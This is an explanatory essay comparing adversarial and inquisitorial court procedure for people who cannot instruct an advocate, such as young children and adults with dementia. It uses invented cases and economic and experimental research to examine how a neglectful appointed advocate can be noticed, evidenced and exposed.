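# Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure for protecting people who cannot speak for themselves

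## The two procedures and the person who cannot instruct an advocate

Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure are the two main ways courts organise a case. Under adversarial procedure, the parties choose the issues, gather the evidence and challenge each other, and the judge decides the case on what they present. Under inquisitorial procedure, the court sets the scope of the case and must establish the relevant facts itself, whatever the parties present. Lawyers associate the adversarial form with common law countries such as England, the United States and Australia, and the inquisitorial form with civil law countries such as France, Italy and Germany.

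Textbook comparisons usually assume a dispute between people who can look after themselves, but in many cases the person with the most at stake cannot choose a lawyer, judge the lawyer's work or complain about it. A court may have to decide, for example, where a two-year-old will live, or whether a care home may restrain a man with advanced dementia. Such a person is a *voiceless party*, and somebody else, usually the court, picks an *appointed advocate* to speak for them. The voiceless party will not report an advocate who does the job badly, so whether anyone notices depends on the other people in the case and the procedure they follow. The same problem arises when an AI agent acts for such a person. Its overseers can set a rival AI advocate against it, or they can question and audit it directly.

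### Who controls the case

The two procedures differ in who sets the issues, gathers the evidence, tests it and may end the case. In the adversarial type the parties do all four. Law Handbook SA's *Adversarial model*, a South Australian guide to the law, explains that each side decides whether to bring or defend a case, which points are in dispute and what evidence to present. The parties test evidence by cross-examination, in which one side's lawyer questions the other side's witnesses. They can also end the case by settling. The judge keeps order and decides. The Bolch Judicial Institute's *Pathways to Justice* (2025) cites the English judge Lord Denning's image of advocates putting weights into the scales while the judge sees which way the balance tilts. Because the judge can weigh only what the parties present, full party control can keep relevant facts from the court, as van Caenegem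 warned in *Adversarial Systems and Adversarial Mindsets* (2003). He thought the poorer party was more likely to lose out.

In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge frames the issues after talking to the parties, orders the collection of evidence and questions the witnesses. The lawyers mostly react. The judge also decides when the inquiry has gone far enough, and doesn't have to stop because the parties agree. But according to van Caenegem, a judge who has gone looking for facts may no longer be independent when deciding what they mean.

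Both descriptions are pure types, and real courts fall somewhere between them. Jolowicz (2003), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Models of Civil Procedure*, could imagine only one truly inquisitorial proceeding, in which a policeman arrives at a brawl and asks what is going on. A judge, unlike the policeman, has nothing to inquire into until somebody complains. Van Caenegem reported that civil law judges rarely use the powers their codes give them to intervene and leave most of the running of a case to the parties, but he could not say whether the reason was habit or lack of time. He still thought these powers important, because parties gather and exchange evidence differently when they know the judge could step in.

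Most family and guardianship courts mix the two types. In *Cheshire West and Chester Council v P and Another* (2011), Baker J called the English Court of Protection, which decides for adults who lack mental capacity, "essentially inquisitorial", yet people still appear there as parties with their own representatives. For a party who cannot speak for themselves, who actually looks for evidence matters more than whether the court is called adversarial or inquisitorial.

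### The appointed advocates

In England a child may have a children's guardian. Cafcass' *What to expect when the court appoints a guardian under Rule 16.4* (2024) describes the guardian as a qualified social worker who instructs a solicitor for the child. A litigation friend conducts the case for an adult without capacity and for some children, and is sometimes a relative and sometimes a public officer called the Official Solicitor. In the United States a guardian ad litem ("guardian for the suit") speaks for the child in court cases about abuse or neglect at home, and may be a lawyer, a social worker or a lay volunteer. In Germany the family court appoints a *Verfahrensbeistand* for a child, and the guardianship court appoints a *Verfahrenspfleger* for an adult when it considers giving a guardian charge of some of that adult's affairs.

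Unlike an ordinary lawyer, many of these advocates provide *best-interests representation*, arguing for what they judge to be good for the person, which may not be what the person wants. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Representation of children in family law and care and protection* (1997) describes a strict version in which the representative must tell the court what the child has said, but has no duty to argue for it and may argue against it. Other places gave the child's wishes more weight. According to the same report, Wisconsin required advocates to follow the instructions of children over twelve, and Hawaii expected a guardian ad litem to represent both the child's instructions and best interests, even where the two conflicted.

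German law also combines them. In *Ausbildung von Verfahrensbeiständen in familiengerichtlichen Verfahren* (Bundestag, 2020), the federal government told members of parliament that a Verfahrensbeistand represents the child's "subjective and objective interests", meaning roughly the child's will and welfare. The order of priority is clearer for adults. According to Deinert's synopsis of the reformed rules, since 2023 a Verfahrenspfleger must follow the person's wishes or, where these are unavailable, what the person would presumably have wanted. International law leaves the choice of model open. Mol's *The Child's Right to Representation of Article 12 UNCRC in Family Law* (2017) notes that the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child asks only that a representative serve the child's interests and nobody else's, and have enough knowledge and experience of working with children.

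The choice of model affects how easily anyone can spot an idle advocate. If an advocate has to convey the person's wishes, a judge can ask what the wishes were and how the advocate learned them. A best-interests advocate who has met nobody can still write a sensible opinion from the papers, and the judge has no instructions to compare it with. The difference between the models is smaller for an infant or someone in late dementia, who cannot state a clear wish about the case, but it remains. An advocate who has to reconstruct what a woman would have wanted must talk to people who knew her, and if the report names no such people, a careful reader will see that the advocate has not done this.

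### What an ordinary client does

Someone who hires a lawyer has several ways of keeping that lawyer diligent. The client gives instructions, which define the lawyer's job, and can see whether the lawyer returns calls, finds the witness and turns up prepared. A dissatisfied client can complain, hire somebody else and, if the lawyer's carelessness has cost money, sue.

A two-year-old or a woman with advanced dementia cannot do any of this. They give no instructions, so nobody can compare what they asked for with what they got. They cannot tell a thorough hearing from a perfunctory one, and would not know where to complain. A new advocate would have to bring any negligence claim on their behalf, and would first have to find out that there was something to claim for.

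Even older children who could decide to dismiss their representative are often not allowed to. The Australian Law Reform Commission reported that a child could not dismiss a best-interests representative, and that the court, rather than the child, might best be considered the client. In Germany, the court does not supervise the representative as a client would. The Bundestag answers describe the Verfahrensbeistand as independent, working on their own responsibility and outside the court's supervision or direction. Asked whether children should be able to reject a Verfahrensbeistand, the government replied that such a right could seriously delay proceedings, and that the parties can challenge the appointment when they appeal against the final decision.

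English law gives a child who can speak up more opportunity to challenge their representation. TV Edwards' *Separate representation for children*, a law firm's guide, describes FW, a child whose solicitor, instructed by the guardian, did not think FW able to give instructions. FW applied to the court to end the solicitor's appointment. An infant cannot make such an application, so an adult has to act. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 16A*, a set of court rules on representing children, anyone who wants the court to replace a child's litigation friend must give reasons and support them with evidence. A court officer then sends the application to the litigation friend and to a parent or guardian of the child or, if there is none, to whoever looks after the child. These safeguards protect advocates from frivolous attack, but an outsider who has only a suspicion will have little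 evidence to file.

### Neglect, misjudgement and disloyalty

*Neglect* here means an advocate's failure to visit, investigate, object or appeal when a diligent advocate would have done so. It differs from honest misjudgement, where the advocate does the work but reaches the wrong answer, and from disloyalty, where the advocate serves someone else, such as a relative who hopes to inherit. Practice Direction 16A has separate requirements for neglect and disloyalty. A litigation friend must conduct the case "fairly and competently" and must have no interest in it that conflicts with the child's.

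A court can look for adverse interests before the case begins. A private person who wants to become a child's litigation friend without a court order must file a signed certificate denying any such interest, and a rival claim to an inheritance may already be on record. The person also promises in the certificate to act competently, but nobody can check in advance whether they will visit the child.

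Some guidance exists on what diligence involves. Cafcass Cymru (2023), the Welsh children's service, tells parents that a guardian will usually meet the child several times. In OLG München's *Betreuungsverfahren* (2021), which concerned a transaction that needed court approval, the Munich appeal court held that a Verfahrenspfleger must form their own view on whether the transaction serves the person. This normally means examining its substance and may mean making inquiries. An English judge, in a judgment excerpted on the legal blog suesspiciousminds, said a litigation friend's role is "not merely a passive one". The judge said that criticising other people's efforts does not fulfil the role, and that the litigation friend may research realistic alternatives and put them to the court.

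All of these leave the advocate discretion, and neglect can pass for discretion. An English children's guardian must contact or seek to interview "such persons as the children's guardian thinks appropriate", as well as anyone the court names. An advocate who spoke to no one can claim to have thought no one appropriate. The result of the case doesn't help much to identify neglect either. An advocate who visits four times and concludes that a restraint is necessary may write the same report, word for word, as one who copied that conclusion from the care plan. Proof of neglect has to come from records of the work (visit dates, notes, the names of people the advocate spoke to), and a judge who sees only the recommendation does not have them.

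### Four steps to exposure

For neglect to do the advocate any harm, or the person any good, four things have to happen. Together they make up *exposure*.

1. **Noticed.** Somebody sees that the advocate has not done what a diligent advocate would have done.
2. **Evidenced.** Somebody obtains a record or a witness that can show it to a judge who is inclined to trust the advocate.
3. **Raised.** Somebody entitled to address the court puts the matter to it.
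4. **Acted on.** The court does something about it, for instance by ordering a visit, replacing the advocate or reopening the decision.

Different people may be responsible for each step, and a problem may not be exposed if any one of them fails. For example, a care assistant might notice the problem but have no right to speak in court, or a judge might hear a well-founded complaint but still prefer to finish the case.

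In an invented example, Mrs Arden is 84 and has advanced dementia. The staff of her care home keep her behind bed rails at night and for much of the afternoon to stop her falling. The local authority that pays for her place asks a court to approve this, and the court appoints an advocate for her. He reads the file, which contains a care plan, a falls assessment and a letter from her doctor, and writes two pages agreeing that the rails are in her best interests. He never visits her. If he did, a night carer would tell him that Mrs Arden tries to climb over the rails and has twice hurt herself doing it, and that she slept quietly during the week the home tried a low bed with a mat beside it.

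Under adversarial procedure, the only other party is the local authority, whose lawyer has no reason to ask how the advocate came to write a report that supports the authority's case. Under inquisitorial procedure, the judge has to establish for herself whether Mrs Arden needs the rails, so she may notice that the advocate's two-page report describes neither the woman nor the room. She is much more likely to notice if she visits Mrs Arden, but judges do not always do so. Under the German rules that Deinert reproduces, a court that intends to skip the personal hearing must as a rule appoint a Verfahrenspfleger. This is a sensible safeguard, but in those cases the advocate may be the only person acting in the proceedings who is supposed to see her, and if he does not visit, possibly none of them will.

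Evidence of whether the advocate visited his client is easy to find if someone looks for it. The home keeps a visitors' book, the advocate may have submitted a time sheet, and the night carer knows what she saw. In an adversarial procedure, the local authority could obtain all three but gains nothing by doing so. A judge with a duty to establish the facts, which German courts have by statute, can send for the book and ask the advocate when he last saw his client. But Van Caenegem observes that such judges rarely intervene, and this is likely to hold here too, because the file looks complete and both parties agree.

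The carer knows most but has the most difficulty raising the matter, because she is not a party and may not know that there is a court case. In an adversarial hearing, that leaves only the authority and the advocate himself to raise it. An inquisitorial judge can raise it without waiting for an application, but Jolowicz's point about complaints also applies here. A complaint about bed rails starts an inquiry into bed rails, so something else has to draw the judge's attention to the advocate.

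Suppose she does learn that he never went to the home. Under either procedure she can send him there or look for a replacement, but she also has a reason to let it pass, because both take time and Mrs Arden is waiting for a decision. If his failure to visit is discovered only after the court has approved the rails, somebody has to appeal, and normally that would be Mrs Arden's advocate.

A daughter who wanted the rails removed would change the answers under the adversarial procedure at every step. She would have reason to ask about visits and request the visitors' book, and as a party she could put what she found before the judge. But if she feared another fall, she would side with the local authority, and again no one would challenge the report.

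## Who has a reason to look for evidence: models and laboratory tests

In the example of Mrs Arden's bed rails, a daughter who wanted the rails gone would have looked for evidence because it could win her the case. Economists have modelled this motive, and their work provides much of the theoretical support for adversarial procedure. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argued that a decision maker can learn more from two partisans, each looking for evidence on one side, than from one neutral investigator who looks on both. The partisans search harder only because of how the decision maker rewards them, not because they are cleverer or more honest than the investigator. The model can therefore also be used to work out what happens when nobody rewards an advocate for searching.

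### One neutral investigator or two partisans

Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, set out a first version of the model, based on ideas he had developed with Dewatripont. A decision maker can favour cause A, favour cause B, or keep a status quo that favours neither. There may be one piece of evidence for A and another for B. If only one turns up, the decision maker favours the cause it supports. If both or neither turn up, the status quo stands. Looking for one piece of evidence takes an investigator time and effort K and succeeds with probability x, and an investigator who does not look finds nothing.

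In Mrs Arden's case, A could be an order to remove the rails, B could be approval of rails by day and night, and the status quo could be a compromise such as rails at night only. The night carer's account of the injuries would be evidence for A, and a record of bad falls before the home put up the rails would be evidence for B.

Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restated the 1999 version and split x into two parts. Evidence for a cause exists with probability α, and a search finds existing evidence with probability q, so x = αq. They also spelled out the assumption, on which everything else depends, that the decision maker can see the evidence but cannot write an enforceable contract about it or about how hard anyone searched. Any reward therefore has to depend on the final decision. Tirole's example was a lawyer whose pay depends on whether and how much the client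 wins, but not on the quality of the lawyer's case.

If x = 0.3 and K = 1, a neutral investigator who searches on both sides in 100 cases finds, on average, evidence for A alone in 21, for B alone in 21, for both in 9 and for neither in 49. He earns a reward whenever the court favours A or B, and nothing when it keeps to the status quo, because paying him for the status quo would only reward him for not searching. Searching on both sides in all 100 cases therefore earns him an average of 42 rewards.

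If he had searched on one side only, he would have earned 30 rewards. The second search also succeeds in 30 cases, but it adds only 12 rewards. In 21 cases it finds evidence where the first search found none, which earns him a reward. In the other 9 it finds evidence that cancels what he already had, and he loses a reward. The second search costs 1 and raises his chance of a reward by 0.12, so it is worthwhile only if the reward is at least 8.33. In general, if the reward is w, his expected gain is xw − K from one search and 2x(1−x)w − 2K from two. He will search twice only if w is at least K/[x(1−2x)].

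With a reward this size, he expects 0.42 × 8.33 = 3.5 per case for work that costs him 2, which leaves him a surplus of 1.5. The court cannot take the surplus away, because he could earn the same 1.5 by searching on only one side.

If each cause instead has its own advocate, each is rewarded only when the court favours his cause. An advocate for A who searches finds evidence in 30 of 100 cases. His rival also finds evidence in 9 of those, so he receives 21 rewards. Each reward must be K/[x(1−x)], or 4.76, to make the search worthwhile, which leaves him no surplus. He can lose a reward because of his rival's evidence, but never because of his own search. The court gets the same evidence as before and pays the two advocates a total of 2 per case instead of 3.5.

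The gap grows as evidence becomes easier to find:

| Chance that a search succeeds (x) | Reward the neutral needs | Surplus the neutral keeps | Reward each partisan needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.50 | 0.25 | 11.11 |
| 0.2 | 8.33 | 0.67 | 6.25 |
| 0.3 | 8.33 | 1.50 | 4.76 |
| 0.4 | 12.50 | 4.00 | 4.17 |
| 0.5 | no reward is enough | – | 4.00 |

When x is above 0.5, the neutral earns fewer rewards by searching twice than by searching once. At 0.6, one search earns him 60 rewards in 100 cases and two searches earn him 48. Tirole found that no reward based on the decision could make him look on both sides when x is above 0.5.

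One qualification is that investigators can hide evidence. A neutral investigator who finds evidence on both sides could hide one piece and collect his reward. Tirole noticed that allowing this would make him work harder when x is above 0.5, but the court would then hear a one-sided case without knowing it. An advocate may also come across evidence for the other cause while looking for evidence for his own, and he has no reason to hand it over. Tirole expected hiding by advocates to leave decision makers at the status quo too often, whereas hiding by a single investigator would push them too often towards one cause.

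Partisan advocates also cost the court more when the search takes time. Beniers and colleagues divided the search into two periods. If A's advocate finds evidence in the first period, B's advocate can no longer win outright, and will go on searching only if the court pays him for bringing the decision back to the status quo. But then he may sometimes be paid when he has done nothing, so the court has to pay more for a win to keep him working. Suppose that evidence exists in 60% of cases and a search finds it half the time, which again makes x = 0.3. On their formulas, each advocate then expects to receive 4.67 and to spend 1.70 on searching, which leaves him a surplus of almost 3. They found that the court could cut this surplus by letting one side finish before the other starts, because it can then base the second advocate's reward on what the first has found. However, this makes the decision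 slower or the search less thorough.

The result in favour of partisans does not apply to an appointed advocate merely because he appears as a party in an adversarial hearing. Whether it applies depends on which of the model's two investigators he resembles. An advocate who must argue for what Mrs Arden wants has a side once he has found out what she wants. A best-interests advocate starts without one. He has to find out both whether the rails harm her and whether they protect her, which is the neutral investigator's job in the model, and if he finds evidence of both, his report will be inconclusive.

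### When the advocate gets a flat fee

In the model, the court (or a client) has set a reward large enough to make each advocate search. An ordinary client does something similar by promising a lawyer a share of the damages. Mrs Arden cannot promise a reward. If the court pays her advocate a flat fee whatever happens, as some courts do, searching costs him 1 and earns him nothing, so in the model he does not search.

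Suppose her advocate is supposed to look for evidence against the rails, and the local authority, which wants them, searches as before. Compared with a case in which both search, the results in 100 cases are as follows:

| What two searches would have found | Cases | Decision if both search | Decision if her advocate does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the rails only | 21 | remove the rails | compromise |
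| Evidence on both sides | 9 | compromise | approve the rails |
| Evidence for the rails only | 21 | approve the rails | approve the rails |
| Nothing | 49 | compromise | compromise |

In 30 cases the court misses evidence that a search would have found. In 9 of those the authority wins although the two findings would have cancelled out, and in the other 21 Mrs Arden gets a compromise when she should have had the rails removed. She never wins, and the authority wins 30 times instead of 21.

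The authority benefits when the advocate is idle. If a win is still worth 4.76 to the authority, its expected gain from searching rises from zero to 0.43 per case, because no opposing evidence cancels its own. An opponent who discovers that the advocate is idle therefore has a reason not to disclose it.

Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey reached a related result in *Information Gatekeepers*, using a model in which two adversaries pay for information that everyone can then see. When information becomes more expensive for one adversary, that side collects less and the other collects more. An advocate who gains nothing from a search is like a party for whom every search is too expensive, except that he could afford it.

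A neutral investigator on a flat fee would not search either. With no evidence, the court would order a compromise in all 100 cases and be wrong in 42 of them, compared with 30 when one partisan is idle. But the 42 errors are split evenly between the sides, so 21 go against Mrs Arden, whereas all 30 do when one partisan is idle. If the court's purpose is to protect her, the arrangement with fewer total errors may be worse.

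The calculation also applies to a judge who leads an inquiry. She draws a salary whatever she finds, and nothing in the model gives her a reason to send for the visitors' book. This fits van Caenegem's observation that such judges rarely intervene. Under the model, the better procedure is whichever one includes somebody with a reason to search, so an idle advocate is not enough to make inquisitorial procedure preferable.

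All of these figures are for someone who responds only to the reward, so they leave out conscience and professional pride. Many advocates on flat fees visit their clients anyway, and a judge may care a great deal about getting the answer right. But a system of checks also has to work on people who lack those motives.

### Other ways to make an advocate search

Paying Mrs Arden's advocate by result would be a poor remedy. If he earns a bonus whenever the court removes the rails, he will look for evidence against them and have no reason to mention the falls. That may be acceptable when somebody else argues well for the rails and the judge knows that he is a partisan, but not when the court relies on him to say what is best for her. If the court instead pays him whenever it approves or rejects the rails, he becomes the neutral investigator again.

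Paying directly for evidence looks more promising. Tirole pointed out that if the court could do this, a reward of K/x for each piece would make one investigator search on both sides. With x = 0.3 the reward is 3.33, which leaves no surplus, and the advantage of having two partisans disappears. *Partisan Advocates*, in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, also covers contracts that pay for both information and the decision, and still finds partisan agents cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

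Whether direct payment works depends on what the court can verify. The court cannot easily define in advance what would count as a useful discovery about Mrs Arden, but a visit leaves an entry in the visitors' book, and the court could refuse to pay without one. In the same lecture, Tirole warned about rewarding only what is easy to measure. A tax collector paid by the amount collected may make taxpayers miserable, and an advocate paid by the visit may spend ten minutes in the lounge and leave before the night carer comes on duty. He would still learn more than he could from the file, so a rule about visits is worth having, as long as nobody treats the entry as proof that he asked the right questions.

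Tirole also thought that reputation matters, since people close to a decision remember who made a good case as well as who won. An advocate who hopes for further appointments wants the judge to think well of him. But the judge sees the two-page report, not the visit he didn't make. If she notices a clear report delivered on time, he will provide that.

The last possibility is somebody who already cares about the result, such as Mrs Arden's daughter. But she may also have a financial interest in a cheaper care home, and many people in Mrs Arden's position have nobody.

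### What the court can conclude from an advocate's silence

A court can sometimes learn from a party's failure to produce evidence. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who investigates a dispute himself with one who invites the two sides to make their cases. Shin found that the arbitrator does better by listening to the parties, even if his own investigation would leave him as well informed, on average, as they are. If he knows which side is more likely to have the relevant facts, he can place the burden of proof on that side and count its failure to produce them against it, and he learns more from that failure than from finding nothing himself.

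In an earlier version, from 1996, Shin attributed the advantage to increasing returns. The better informed an interested party already is, the more a further improvement in its information helps the decision, which is not true of the arbitrator's own information. This result is encouraging where a party knows a great deal, but it gives no reason to expect much from an advocate who has only read the file and so knows very little.

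A court can learn from an advocate's silence only if he looked for evidence and would have reported what he found. Suppose, as before, that evidence against the rails exists in 60% of cases and a search finds it half the time. If a diligent advocate finds nothing, the court should lower its estimate that such evidence exists from 60% to 43%. If he never looked, the estimate should stay at 60%. A judge who wrongly believes that he looked will be somewhat reassured about the rails without good reason. She may be worse off than with no advocate, because she would then at least know that nobody had checked.

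Shin's argument is useful here because the court can put the burden on the side that has the records. The care home and the local authority know about the falls, the injuries and the week with the low bed. If the authority must prove that nothing less restrictive would work and account for what its own records contain, the result depends less on whether Mrs Arden's advocate did his job, though somebody still has to notice that a page of the records is missing.

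### Informed parties with opposed interests

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. In their model, the parties can hide information but cannot forge it. A sophisticated decision maker, who knows what each party wants and which facts matter, may not need competition, because she can ask a single party for the facts and assume the worst about anything it leaves out. Competition does not generally make up for a lack of that knowledge, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare.

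Mrs Arden's judge is trying to advance her welfare, which meets that condition for at least one of the parties. But as Beniers and colleagues observed, the parties in Milgrom and Roberts's model already have their information, whereas those in Dewatripont and Tirole's must work to get it. A sceptical judge can assume the worst about what a party is hiding, but an advocate who has never met his client has nothing to hide except that fact, so the judge's scepticism will not draw out anything else. If he has copied his conclusion from the authority's care plan, the interests are not opposed either.

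*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) lets the parties decide what to find out. Several "senders" each choose an investigation, and a "receiver" sees the results and acts on them. Competition increases when the senders stop colluding, when more senders join, or when their interests become less alike. None of these changes makes the set of possible outcomes less informative. The receiver learns everything when two senders want exactly opposite things and a further technical condition holds on how the senders' payoffs depend on her beliefs. The main reason is that a sender can always add to what the others reveal but cannot remove any of it.

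The result depends heavily on the assumptions that investigations take no time, effort or money and that every sender can carry out any investigation. Neither holds for an advocate who would have to spend an afternoon travelling to a care home and may not know that there is a night carer to ask. If investigating were no trouble, this kind of neglect would be rare, since advocates neglect their clients to save themselves the trouble.

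But even when investigations are free, an advocate who doesn't care about the result adds no information. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's analysis, an outcome is stable when no sender would gain by revealing more. A sender paid a flat fee never gains by revealing more, so adding one to the case doesn't change the stable outcomes. This is consistent with their theorem, because the court learns no less than before. They also cautioned that competition can leave the receiver worse off when it changes the kind of information she gets without making it more or less informative overall.

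Other economists have found that neither procedure is always better. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weighed the parties' better information against the neutrality of an ideal inquirer. In their adversarial model, the court relies on the most favourable piece of evidence that each party can produce. In their inquisitorial model, it takes the average of everything the inquirer finds. The adversarial model has an obvious weakness for a voiceless party. If only the authority has looked for evidence, the court has the piece most favourable to the authority and nothing from the other side to balance it.

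Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But they thought inquisitorial procedure might still be better overall, because the state controls all the spending on investigation, while in an adversarial case each party's wealth limits what it can spend. If the state pays for Mrs Arden's advocate, her own wealth may not matter much. But the state then decides how much searching is done on her side under either procedure, and it may also be paying for her opponent.

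Put together, the models depend on conditions that an ordinary dispute between two companies might meet and that Mrs Arden's case does not:

| Model | What the result needs | Does it hold for a voiceless party with an idle advocate? |
|---|---|---|
| Dewatripont and Tirole | Someone rewards each advocate for winning | No, if the fee is flat |
| Shin | The parties have information, so that silence means something | Partly, since the authority has records but the advocate may know nothing |
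| Milgrom and Roberts | Informed parties, and either opposed interests or a court that seeks their welfare | The court seeks her welfare, but the advocate is not informed |
| Gentzkow and Kamenica | Free investigations, and senders who care about the result | No |

### Laboratory tests

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested experimentally how hard people search for evidence under each procedure. Participants played attorneys investigating a dispute and could buy facts about it. Some worked for one client against an opposing attorney, and others worked for the court. The attorneys with a client searched harder than the court's investigators when the facts found so far went against that client.

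This fits the idea that partisans have more reason to keep looking for evidence. It also adds to Dewatripont and Tirole's simple model, which does not include extra effort by the losing side. But when the weaker side searches harder, the judge hears more evidence for it than a fair sample of the facts would contain, and may think the case is closer than it is. Someone in Mrs Arden's position might welcome that distortion, because the court would at least hear the evidence against restraint. She would benefit from it only if her advocate noticed that she was losing and cared enough to search harder.

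In an earlier study by the same group, *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972), Thibaut, Walker and Lind had either one person or two people present the facts of a case. Having two presenters reduced the effect of the decision makers' initial bias. That is a good reason to have a second presenter when a judge is inclined to accept the care plan. But the experimenters supplied the facts, so the second presenter did not have to discover anything.

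In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) tested which procedure uncovers a fact that one side would like to hide. A "referee" had to decide between two parties, only one of whom deserved to win. In the adversarial version, the parties developed and presented the facts, and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the questioning, and the parties were only witnesses with a stake in the outcome.

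Which procedure worked better depended on whether the party who deserved to win had a clue to what the other was hiding. When only the party who deserved to lose knew the fact that would discredit him, the inquisitorial procedure brought out more of the truth and led to more accurate decisions. When his opponent had a clue, the adversarial procedure did better on both counts, because the opponent knew what to ask. Without a clue, the opponent was in no better position than the referee, and the adversarial procedure gave the referee no way to help.

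This experiment is the most relevant to an idle advocate. Suppose the care home knows about Mrs Arden's two injuries and would prefer not to discuss them. If her advocate has spoken to the night carer, he has a clue, and adversarial questioning will probably serve Mrs Arden well. If he has only read the file, he has no clue, and Mrs Arden would do better with a judge who asks her own questions. The advocate's neglect therefore changes which procedure is better for Mrs Arden, but the judge cannot tell which one that is, because the report does not show whether he has a clue.

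Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, used the same data to examine how referees decided when neither procedure had revealed the decisive fact. They tested Shin's prediction that adversarial decision makers would be more accurate when one party was better informed, because they could draw conclusions from what that party failed to say. Instead, the inquisitorial referees were more accurate. The adversarial referees were more inclined to divide the stake equally, which Block and Parker took as support for Dewatripont and Tirole's expectation that adversarial procedure favours moderate outcomes.

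So people may be worse at drawing conclusions from silence than Shin's arbitrator is, even when the parties do know something. The tendency to split the difference could also hurt a voiceless party. Mrs Arden climbs over the rails at night, but a judge who has heard a confident authority and a vague advocate might order rails at night only, because that sounds fair.

Two other experiments are more favorable to adversarial procedure. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) found that competition between two expert witnesses led them to tell the truth and improved their listeners' decisions. Brocas and colleagues also tested their model in a laboratory, and participants behaved much as it predicted, making mistakes about 15% of the time. This gives some support to the model's prediction that one side will search more when searching becomes more expensive for the other. In both experiments, the competitors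 had something to gain from competing.

Neither Lind, Thibaut and Walker nor Block and colleagues tested an advocate whose client cannot watch. Lind and his co-authors gave the partisan attorneys a client to win for, and Block and colleagues let the parties speak for themselves. A researcher could adapt the first design to Mrs Arden's situation by paying some of the attorneys a flat fee, letting them keep whatever they did not spend on facts, and giving them clients who never learn how many facts they bought. The number of facts bought would measure neglect directly. A second group of participants, playing judges or opposing attorneys, could try to tell from the finished reports which attorneys had bought none.

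## When opposing parties expose a neglectful advocate

In a contested case, the opposing party can monitor an advocate whose client cannot. Parents who may lose a child will read an advocate's unfavourable report closely, and their lawyers can attack it. This is the best practical argument for adversarial procedure, because such scrutiny works even if the advocate has no conscience and earns the same fee regardless of effort. However, it requires an opponent who gains something by attacking.

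### What an opponent can do

In an invented child-protection court case, Leah is two and lives with foster parents. The local authority wants her to stay there, and her mother wants her back. Leah's guardian has read the authority's file and met Leah once, for twenty minutes. He has never seen her with her mother. He recommends that she stay in foster care.

Leah's mother went to every contact session, so she knows that the guardian came to none. Where the rules let the parties question a guardian, her lawyer can ask him how often he saw Leah and whom he telephoned. The lawyer can also ask for his notes and time sheets, and call a psychologist who has watched mother and daughter together. If the judge relies on the guardian's report anyway, the mother can appeal. She can also compare his one meeting with the several that Cafcass Cymru tells parents to expect.

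A judge with only the report would probably learn none of this. Leah's mother has the kind of clue that made adversarial questioning work in Block and colleagues' experiment. She is also losing, which gives her more reason to search.

Opposing parties are an imperfect check because a parent's lawyer has the same reason to attack a diligent guardian as a neglectful one. If lawyers accuse every guardian who opposes the parent of a thin investigation, the judge learns nothing from the accusation. The judge needs facts that distinguish a good guardian from a bad one, such as the dates of visits. Cross-examination is much more valuable when it produces those facts than when it only makes the guardian look nervous.

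### What the opponent gains

An advocate who works only from the file will usually agree with whoever wrote it. In Leah's case the authority wrote the file, so the guardian's neglect helps the authority and hurts her mother. An opponent who exposes neglect is therefore likely to be fighting the party that wrote the file, and often the case has no such opponent.

| Situation | Noticed | Evidenced | Raised | Acted on |
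|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent profits from the neglect | Often | Possible, but nobody asks for the records | No | No |
| The opponent's interest matches the voiceless party's | Yes | Yes, if the opponent can get the records | Yes | Partly: the court may discount the report but keep the advocate |
| Everyone present agrees | Rarely | No | No | No |
| A relative or other third party objects | Yes | Sometimes | Only if the court will hear them | Sometimes, and often late |

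Suppose the authority's lawyer also realises that the guardian barely met Leah. If she tells the judge, the court may order more work, which would delay the decision and might produce evidence that helps the mother. She has one selfish reason to speak, because a decision based on a bad report is easier to overturn, but that matters only if somebody is likely to appeal. Mrs Arden's local authority doesn't have to worry about an appeal, since the only person who could bring one for her is the advocate who never visited.

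### When the opponent wants the same thing

Now suppose that Leah would be better off with her mother. Her mother, acting in her own interest, then does the work that the guardian failed to do, at least for the first three steps. The fourth is harder, because the mother wants to win the case, and getting Leah a better guardian is only one way to do that.

To use made-up numbers, the mother has a 20% chance of getting Leah back if nobody challenges the report. If her lawyer shows that the guardian hardly investigated, the judge gives the report less weight and her chance rises to 40%. She could then ask for a proper investigation, which would raise her chance to 60% if it favoured her and lower it to 10% if it went against her. Asking is worthwhile only if she thinks the investigation is at least 60% likely to favour her. Otherwise she does better to discredit the report and stop, and Leah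 keeps a guardian whom the court no longer trusts. If the mother attacks the investigation but opposes a new one, the judge can take this as a sign that she doubts a new one would favour her, though she may simply not want Leah to wait another four months.

The mother may also be unable to challenge the guardian effectively. Murphy wrote in *Revitalizing the Adversary System in Family Law* (2010) that half of the people in American family cases had no lawyer in court. Leah's mother might know that the guardian missed every contact session but not know how to request his notes or question him.

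Criticizing the guardian can also count against a mother. *The Empty Promise of the Fourth Amendment in the Family Regulation System* (2023) argues that American child welfare agencies use the expectation of cooperation to get parents' consent to searches, and treat parents who object as a danger to their children. A mother who has learned this from the agency may hesitate to accuse her daughter's guardian of laziness. If she says nothing, the judge may take her silence as agreement with the report.

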